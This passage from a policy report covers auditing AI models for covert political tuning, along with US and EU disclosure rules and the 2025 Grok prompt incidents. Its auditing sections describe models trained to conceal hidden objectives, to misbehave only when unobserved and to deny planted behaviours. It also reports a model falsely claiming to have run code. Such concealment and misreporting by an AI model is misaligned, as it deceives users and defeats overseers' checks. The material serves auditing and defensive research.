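2. At each position, both versions score every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A program subtracts the original's score from the tuned model's, $\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$, where $x$ is the text so far.
3. The program lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at that position.
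4. It counts how many of the 30,000 lists each token appears in.
5. The auditor reads the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

If the original model gives "tenants" a score of 2.0 at some position and the tuned model gives it 3.5, the difference is 1.5. The change might not show up in the tuned model's answers, because the model may be very unlikely to write the word there even with the higher score. But a word whose score rises slightly at thousands of unrelated positions still stands out in the count.

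Diff Mining found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method in every comparison Kocher and colleagues ran, including those where the training data contained more ordinary text than text about the planted subject. The agent's guesses improved too. A second version groups words that tend to rise together. For a model trained on both baking and programming, one group contained mostly baking terms and another mostly programming terms.

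A list of words shows the subject of the training more clearly than its direction. "Tenants" and "landlords" might rise after training on either side of the rent control debate, so an auditor who found them would still have to question the model about housing to learn which side it favours. Some planted behaviours appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual reference texts, so an audit for political tuning could sensibly add news and opinion articles.

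### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, proposed testing a model by training it further. The idea is that a model which already has a tendency should need less change to display it openly. The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and trains the model on them for a short time, allowing only a small, randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters to change. A judge then scores how strongly the model shows the behaviour. The auditor repeats the training with all the parameters free and divides the first score by the second:

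$$R=\frac{e(M_p)}{e(M_1)}$$

Here $e$ is the judge's score and $M_p$ is the model after training with a fraction $p$ of the parameters. If a suspect model scored 60 with 5% of the parameters and 80 with all of them, $R$ would be 0.75. A comparison model that scored 20 and 80 would have an $R$ of 0.25, and the difference would be evidence that the suspect already had the tendency.

Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody was checking, along with five well-behaved counterparts. Ten prompting techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour failed to distinguish the two groups, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished the models in all five pairs. The fraction has to be in the right range, because with too few parameters neither model learns anything, and with too many both learn easily.

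The researchers also tested seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours described below. One had learned to be sceptical of AI legislation. They tested it with training examples of a related stance, which dismissed internal safety checks and argued for releasing powerful models quickly. All seven models learned a behaviour related to their planted one more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the parameters could change. The researchers chose these seven because they showed their planted behaviours clearly, so the result doesn't indicate how often the method would work on subtler cases.

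The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had failed to draw out of the model.

The auditor must know what to suspect, which is easier for politics than for most hidden behaviours because the contested issues are well known. For example, the auditor could train one copy of an assistant to argue for rent control and another to argue against it, then do the same with the previous version. Without the previous version for comparison, an ordinary lean from pretraining might look like tuning. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often their method raises false alarms or misses real cases.

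### Auditing games

Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, and further training made it conceal this. Three of the four teams discovered the objective. Kocher and colleagues note that not every team succeeded, even with tens of hours of work. On an open copy of the model, a single pass of Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of the 52 claims, including "chocolate".

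Games with human players are hard to repeat because the players can't play again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) replaced the players with an AI agent. The benchmark contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to admit it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

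| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access it requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chat | 35.5% |
| Records of automated test conversations | Chat | 30.9% |
| Many replies whose first words another model had chosen | Control over the start of a reply | 51.6% |
| Many messages the model wrote in the role of a user | Unformatted text input | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text | Unformatted text input | 58.0% |
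| Answers from a version steered towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The three best tools need more control than a normal chat window allows, but they don't need access to the weights. Much of their success came from using a second model to write varied inputs. When the agent wrote the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone. Steering towards honesty hurt the investigation because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued those false reports.

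The other tools that use the weights helped with only some models. Sheshadri and colleagues had planted each behaviour by training some models on documents that described it and others on example conversations. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations. Stance tuning with a reward also teaches by example, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate of how often the agent would detect it.

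Two of the 14 behaviours resemble political stances. One is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the other is scepticism towards AI regulation when specific laws come up. When the agent could only chat with a model that had learned the scepticism from documents, it found the stance in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which picked up features related to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with a tool that describes hidden states in words, and in 15 with either of two prompting tools.

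These rates may understate what a political audit could achieve. The agent had to consider any kind of misbehaviour, whereas an auditor looking for stance tuning can work through a list of issues. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, also often failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence, and a stronger agent might fail less often.

### How far these results apply to political tuning

No published study appears to have tried Diff Mining or limited-parameter fine-tuning on a model tuned to be liberal or conservative. The closest tests involved a stance on AI regulation, which is narrower than a general political lean.

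Broad training is likely to leave weaker traces. Minder and colleagues found little or no sign of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, and they warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistically easy to read. The political models by Gaebler and colleagues fall between these two cases, since their training covered many issues and more than half of the examples were not political. A company that adds a political criterion to its normal training would train on even more varied examples.

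Diffing also requires an earlier version of the model that the auditor can trust. This is easy to get when somebody has altered an open-weight model, because the original is public. For a closed model, only the developer has the earlier versions. Diffing would miss a stance that entered before the oldest available version, because both versions being compared would contain it.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) avoids this requirement by comparing unrelated models. A crosscoder learns features from two models at once and identifies those that only one of them uses. When Llama 3.1 8B was compared with a Qwen model, Qwen had a unique feature linked to support for the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama had one linked to American exceptionalism. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening its Party-linked feature produced propaganda,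 and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. The comparison shows that the two models differ politically, but either feature could have come from the pretraining text rather than a later decision by the developer.

An auditor could also track known political signals from one model version to the next, such as the partisan direction that *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) identified in Llama 3.1 8B. A change in how strongly a new version uses that direction would be worth investigating. Individual features are less reliable. If the five political features that were inactive in the chat model became active again, that would not be a clear warning, because Tam found that one of them also responded in the base model to sentence openings about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

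## Disclosure and audit requirements

A company's reward and training records can reveal an implanted viewpoint that isn't evident from its assistant's answers, but outsiders see those records only if the company discloses them. In 2025, xAI began publishing some of the instructions it gives its assistant, Grok, after changes to them had altered Grok's political answers.

### The Grok incidents of 2025

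In February 2025, somebody at xAI instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed the change on one employee.

In the next incident, early on 14 May, somebody altered the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, according to The Decoder (2025). Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, often when they had asked about something else. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies. The company didn't name the person responsible.

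Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists what xAI promised afterwards. The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub (a site for sharing code), stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. xAI already had a review process in May, but whoever made the change got around it.

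Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek (2025) could report the instruction in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* because the prompt was public. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI instead blamed an update on the night of 7 July that had fed Grok outdated instructions through another part of its code for 16 hours. If that is right, someone who read only the published prompt would have missed some of the instructions Grok was following.

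Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem in the prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model, Maginative reports. Three days later, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI described another fault. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was made by xAI, and searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this. The company's explanation does not involve an instruction to consult Musk, so reading the earlier prompt would probably not have revealed this behavior.

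People noticed these incidents because the answers were strange, and xAI could fix most of them by editing text. A criterion used in training leaves no text in the finished product, and its effects may look like ordinary answers.

### What the US government requires of its suppliers

The most specific American rules on political slant in AI models are in Executive Order 14319, which applies only to models that federal agencies buy. It bars developers from intentionally encoding undisclosed partisan judgments in those models. According to the text in the Federal Register, the government should be slow to regulate how privately sold models work. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these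 terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. A vendor could supply all four without mentioning the reward model.

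An agency that wants more information can ask about training steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. If the vendor didn't develop the model, the agency can also ask what the vendor has changed, including by fine-tuning. The memo doesn't mention reward criteria or weights, though an agency could reasonably ask for them as information about the vendor's training activities. National security systems are exempt, and agencies don't have to apply the requirements to models they acquire under a free open-source licence. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

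Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a serious problem here, because a vendor that covertly tuned a model would also choose the tests.

Agencies have since written the principles into contracts in different ways. A clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) says the model's default answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user asks for a particular perspective. On this point the clause is stricter than the executive order, which forbids only intentional judgments that are not disclosed, because it would also cover accidental or disclosed bias. The contractor must test for bias with paired prompts where feasible, give advance written notice of changes likely to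 affect neutrality, and describe any fine-tuning of another company's model if the government asks.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, dropped a ban on partisan or ideological judgments from the final version of its AI clause, which took effect on 19 October. In August 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the draft, including to its "unbiased AI principles". Under the final version, contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). They have seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias. The government may run its own automated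 tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend the model at any time.

The Pentagon issued templates for its own contracts the day after the GSA clause took effect. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory but that each part of the department may adapt the wording to the risk.

Covertly tuning the stance of a model sold to an agency would therefore break a contract that contains the order's principle or the Energy Department's clause. It is less clear whether it would break the GSA clause, because a model's answer can be one-sided even if every fact in it is correct. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model is covered if it sells the model to the government. These requirements don't apply to assistants that the public uses, but they could affect them indirectly, since a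 developer might prefer to sell agencies and consumers the same model.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act covers consumer products, and its closest match to covert stance tuning is a ban on manipulative systems. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The aim or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour, and the system must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

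Suppose a developer secretly trains an assistant to favour rent control, and a tenant who asks it about housing policy then votes for a candidate who promises rent control. The developer has arguably used a deceptive technique. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on such techniques is meant to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions. The ban's other conditions are harder to meet, because a regulator would have to show that the slant appreciably impaired the tenant's ability to make an informed decision, and the average shifts in opinion in the experiments on slanted text were modest.

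In most cases, covert stance tuning would probably not break the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems. The biggest obstacle is probably the ban's harm requirement. The explanatory text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu refers "in particular" to harm to people's physical or psychological health or their financial interests. It does not list changed votes, although the words "in particular" leave room for other kinds of harm. The case for applying the ban would be stronger for a covert campaign to swing a national election through a popular assistant than for a slant on housing policy. The ban does apply to companies that fine-tune other people's models, because it covers anyone who puts a manipulative system on the market.

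The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which brings stricter duties. An amendment this year postponed those duties until December 2027. Whether they apply depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions and marketing, and a company that hides its tuning is unlikely to state that its system is meant to influence voters.

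Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). They don't have to tell users anything about the AI's viewpoint.

### European duties for model developers

The AI Act's documentation rules are more promising for an auditor. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including details of the model's training, and provide it to the Commission's AI Office on request. DATUREX's *Annex XI* reproduces the list of required contents, which includes the training methods, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A political criterion used as a reward fits the last item well.

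A developer can't avoid the documentation rule by adding the scoring criterion after launch. Under the Commission's guidelines, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises them, later fine-tuning by the original developer is part of the same model's life cycle, and the developer must keep the documentation up to date. The public can't read this documentation. It gets a summary of the training content, which need not include how the answers were scored. A developer could therefore tune an assistant covertly and still comply with the documentation rule by recording the criterion accurately.

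A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ calculations, so for such a model the threshold is at least $3.3\times10^{22}$. The $76 training run on Qwen3-8B estimated earlier falls far below it. Running a model takes roughly 2 calculations per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. The policy reads and writes 64 million tokens, the judge reads 76.8 million, and training covers 64 million, so the total is about

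$$8\times10^{9}\times(2\times64+2\times76.8+6\times64)\times10^{6}\approx5.3\times10^{18}$$

The run would have to be more than 6,000 times larger to reach even the lowest threshold. The rule was written when more computing seemed a fair sign of a more important change, but a cheap reward model can produce an important change with little computing. Even a company that did cross the threshold would normally have to document only its own changes and new data. However, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that crossed it by modifying one of the most advanced models would take on the full set of duties for such models.

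Developers of the most advanced models, usually those trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These include harmful manipulation, according to Xinhua. Secretly tuning a very popular assistant to favor a viewpoint might count, and a developer that knew about it would have trouble defending its omission from the assessment.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, it can demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order changes and impose fines. It has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on a model, and for whistleblowers who work with a developer. The whistleblower channel could matter a good deal for stance tuning, because an employee who comes across a one-sided criterion can recognise it without technical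 analysis.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, who also have to deal with hacking and loss of control (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

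### US state laws

Several state laws address related issues but don't cover viewpoints implanted in AI assistants. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. An assistant that discloses that it is an AI complies, regardless of any political slant. California's newer law on frontier models requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties, but not how they handle political slant.

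A third California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026. It also covers companies that substantially modify a model, including by fine-tuning, so it applies to some companies that the European threshold exempts. However, the summary describes datasets in general terms, so a description such as "questions and answers about public policy" could apply to a balanced training file or a completely one-sided one.

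General consumer-protection law may be the best fit. States and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about a product. A company that advertised its assistant as neutral while knowingly training it to take sides would be making a false claim, whether it developed the model or fine-tuned someone else's. A company that made no claim about neutrality would be harder to pursue, because the state would have to show that customers reasonably assumed the assistant was neutral and that the omission mattered to them.

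Officials can also use such laws against answers they dislike. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, saying that their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism and might have deceived consumers. Such a ranking is an opinion, and nobody had shown that the companies tuned their models to give it.

State rules may not last in their current form, because the White House has issued an order aimed at state regulation of AI. In *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, GovWin expects states to challenge the order in court.

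### What companies publish voluntarily

*The Verge* reported in May 2025 that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies that published their system prompts (*xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*). Anthropic and OpenAI also publish long statements of how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should take an objective point of view by default and must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda.

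Critics can use these documents to hold the companies to what they said. If Claude started volunteering opinions on abortion, anyone could point to the sentence it contradicted. But the documents don't show what the training rewarded. Anthropic has published examples of the criteria it has used for political even-handedness. These are only part of the list, and readers can't tell how much each one counted.

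The missing weights matter because Gaebler and colleagues pushed a model towards either side by changing only two of them. A company could do the same without changing its public statement.

Both companies have also published tests of political bias. Anthropic's, from November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and the company released the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat it. OpenAI's test, published a month earlier, used about 500 prompts on 100 topics and measured five kinds of bias. OpenAI also applied its method to real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. By contrast, the Washington Post found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, but the Post tested a newer model and asked only about politics, which most ChatGPT conversations don't involve.

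Each company chose its own questions and definition of bias and used its own model as the main grader. The results show how a particular version leans, but not whether anyone intended it to. They also cover only the models as the company supplies them. A business that fine-tunes one of these models can advertise its version as "built on" the original without repeating the test.

### Comparing possible duties

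The table compares five duties that lawmakers could impose. Some already exist in part, for federal suppliers or in the EU.

| Duty | Who it would reach | What it would reveal | Cost | How it could be evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and their weights | Developers, and fine-tuners if the law includes them | What the company asked training to reward | Low, apart from any loss of trade secrets | An incomplete or vague list |
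| Notify users of changes that affect stances | Whoever runs the assistant | That answers on an issue have changed, and when | Low for the notice, more for the testing behind it | A narrow definition of what counts, or a notice nobody reads |
| Keep earlier versions for auditors | Anyone who trains a model and controls its weights | What changed between versions | Low for storage, higher for running old models | Keeping too few versions, or starting after the change |
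| Give auditors access to the reward and data | Developers and larger fine-tuners | Whether someone asked for the stance and how the judge applied the criterion | High, mostly for staff and security | Incomplete records, or an auditor who depends on the company |
| Test before release | Developers, fine-tuners and companies that deploy their models | The direction and size of a lean, whatever its cause | Low to moderate | Questions that miss the tuned issue |

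Publishing a reward model's criteria is the most direct safeguard against implanted viewpoints, because the criteria are short and anyone can read them. A dishonest company could still publish a false list, but consumer-protection law can already punish false statements to customers, whereas keeping quiet about a criterion is mostly legal today. Publication would also make it harder for an insider to implant a viewpoint secretly, because colleagues could compare the published list with the one in use.

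Publishing the criterion alone can mislead readers. A criterion that sounds fair may still produce a lean because of the judge's own values, and readers can't see that without the scores. This is a reason to combine publication with testing before release, which would also detect unintended leans.

Testing is affordable. To detect a shift of 0.2 points on each of 100 topics, after correcting for multiple tests, an auditor needs about 934 answers per topic from each version. Generating all 186,800 answers would cost about $45 at the earlier price for Qwen3-8B, or $4,500 for a model a hundred times as expensive. Judging them would cost extra. The company shouldn't know all the questions in advance, because it could then tune the model to do well on those alone.

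Storage costs even less. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, take up 5.6 terabytes. At a typical cloud storage price of two cents per gigabyte a month, each saved version would cost about $112 a month. A LoRA is so small that storing it costs almost nothing. Running an old model costs more, but only during an audit. This duty could have let Timoneda put new questions to Grok 3, which is no longer available.

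Notices to users are the hardest duty to define. Almost every update changes some political answers slightly, and users would soon ignore a warning that came with every update. A workable rule might require a notice when answers on a fixed test shift by more than a set amount, or whenever the company changes a criterion about a contested issue. The GSA's rule illustrates the difficulty, since contractors must report a "material change that materially increases" bias but initially decide for themselves what is material.

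Giving auditors access to the reward model and training data would reveal the most but also take the most work, so it probably makes sense only for widely used assistants or where a less demanding test has found something suspicious. If a small company uses only one criterion and a few thousand training examples, requiring it to keep the records for some years would be a reasonable substitute.

### Who decides what is neutral

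A government that can punish bias can also decide what counts as bias. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that when Trump signed the procurement order, he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts the truth, and a later administration could name a different one. Even the softened GSA clause lets the government test for "other factors determined by the Government". A company that depends on federal contracts may adjust its consumer product to suit whoever is in office, and its users would then get a viewpoint influenced by the government.

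Duties to disclose and keep records largely spare officials from deciding which answers are balanced. If a published criterion favours rent control, supporters and opponents of rent control can both see that it does. Testing still requires some judgment about balance, since somebody has to choose the questions and the scale. Several independent testers with different standards would be safer than one official test. They could publish how far an assistant's answers shift between versions, which is easier to agree on than the correct midpoint.

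In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a social media platform's selection of posts as protected expression and said that a state may not interfere with it to achieve what the state sees as a better balance of views. Developers can argue that training an assistant is a similar editorial choice, but courts haven't settled whether an assistant's answers are anyone's speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, that Character.AI's chatbot output was protected.

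If training is an editorial choice, courts in the United States would probably strike down a law requiring neutral answers from consumer assistants. A disclosure requirement has a better chance, since courts have long let governments require businesses to state plain facts about their products. But it isn't certain to survive. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, because this forced them to speak on controversial subjects. Requiring companies to give their existing criteria to an auditor seems easier to defend than requiring them to describe their politics in public.

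### Trade secrets

Companies object that criteria, weights and training data are valuable to competitors. xAI has challenged California's training-data law in court partly on this ground. Governments have generally accommodated the concern. The procurement order discourages agencies from demanding weights, and the GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

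The objection is strong for a complete reward system, which may represent years of work on making an assistant accurate and useful, but much weaker for the criteria on contested political issues. A competitor gains little from learning that a company rewards fair treatment of both sides, and Anthropic has already published similar statements. A law could require companies to publish those criteria and disclose the rest only to auditors bound by confidentiality. Auditors would still need to see the whole list of criteria, since otherwise the company alone would decide which ones were political. They would not always need the model's weights, since Diff Mining works without them.

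### Open-weight models

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can tune a copy and upload it under a new name, possibly from another country. The five duties would do little to constrain an anonymous uploader. The EU exempts most free open-source models, but not the most advanced ones, from its technical documentation requirements. Developers of exempt models must still publish a training summary. A strict rule for everyone who releases weights would also burden the many researchers and small companies who modify models for harmless reasons.

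Regulators can reach the businesses that offer such a copy to the public, because these businesses usually have a name, an address and an income. Regulators could require them to record which model they use and where it came from, and to test it before release. The GSA clause treats models differently depending on how much of their development is public. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a model is "fully open" only if its training code and datasets are published along with its weights. Contractors don't have to pass on some of the requirements on foreign control to suppliers of fully open models. This exemption doesn't cover models for which only the weights are published, which is sensible for auditing because an auditor can't tell from the weights alone what training rewarded.

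Open weights also help auditors, who can compare an altered copy with the public original without anyone's permission. Model hosts could make this easier by asking uploaders to name the version they started from.

### Whether a disclosed lean is acceptable

Some people would object to treating every political lean as a problem. Readers can buy a conservative or socialist newspaper, and it's hard to see why they shouldn't have a conservative or socialist assistant. Someone who chooses Gab's Arya for its advertised conservatism hasn't been deceived. Trump's order accepts disclosed leans in principle, since it allows judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user". The Energy Department's clause does not, but a public body that serves people of all parties has a better reason than a private customer to insist on neutral defaults.

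On this view, the law should regulate concealment and leave political slant to the market. That would protect editorial freedom, and regulators would not have to define neutrality. It would also target deception, which is the main objection to covert tuning.

However, the evidence on persuasion suggests that disclosure won't remove the influence. Fox News continued to affect votes long after its politics were obvious, and warning people about a biased assistant had mixed results in experiments. Disclosure also has to reach the person reading the answer. A company that builds a housing-advice service on a model may learn of the model's lean from its documentation, but the tenant who uses the service will never see that documentation. For a disclosed lean to be legitimate, each company in the chain would have to pass the information on, and the last one would have to show it where people ask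 their questions.
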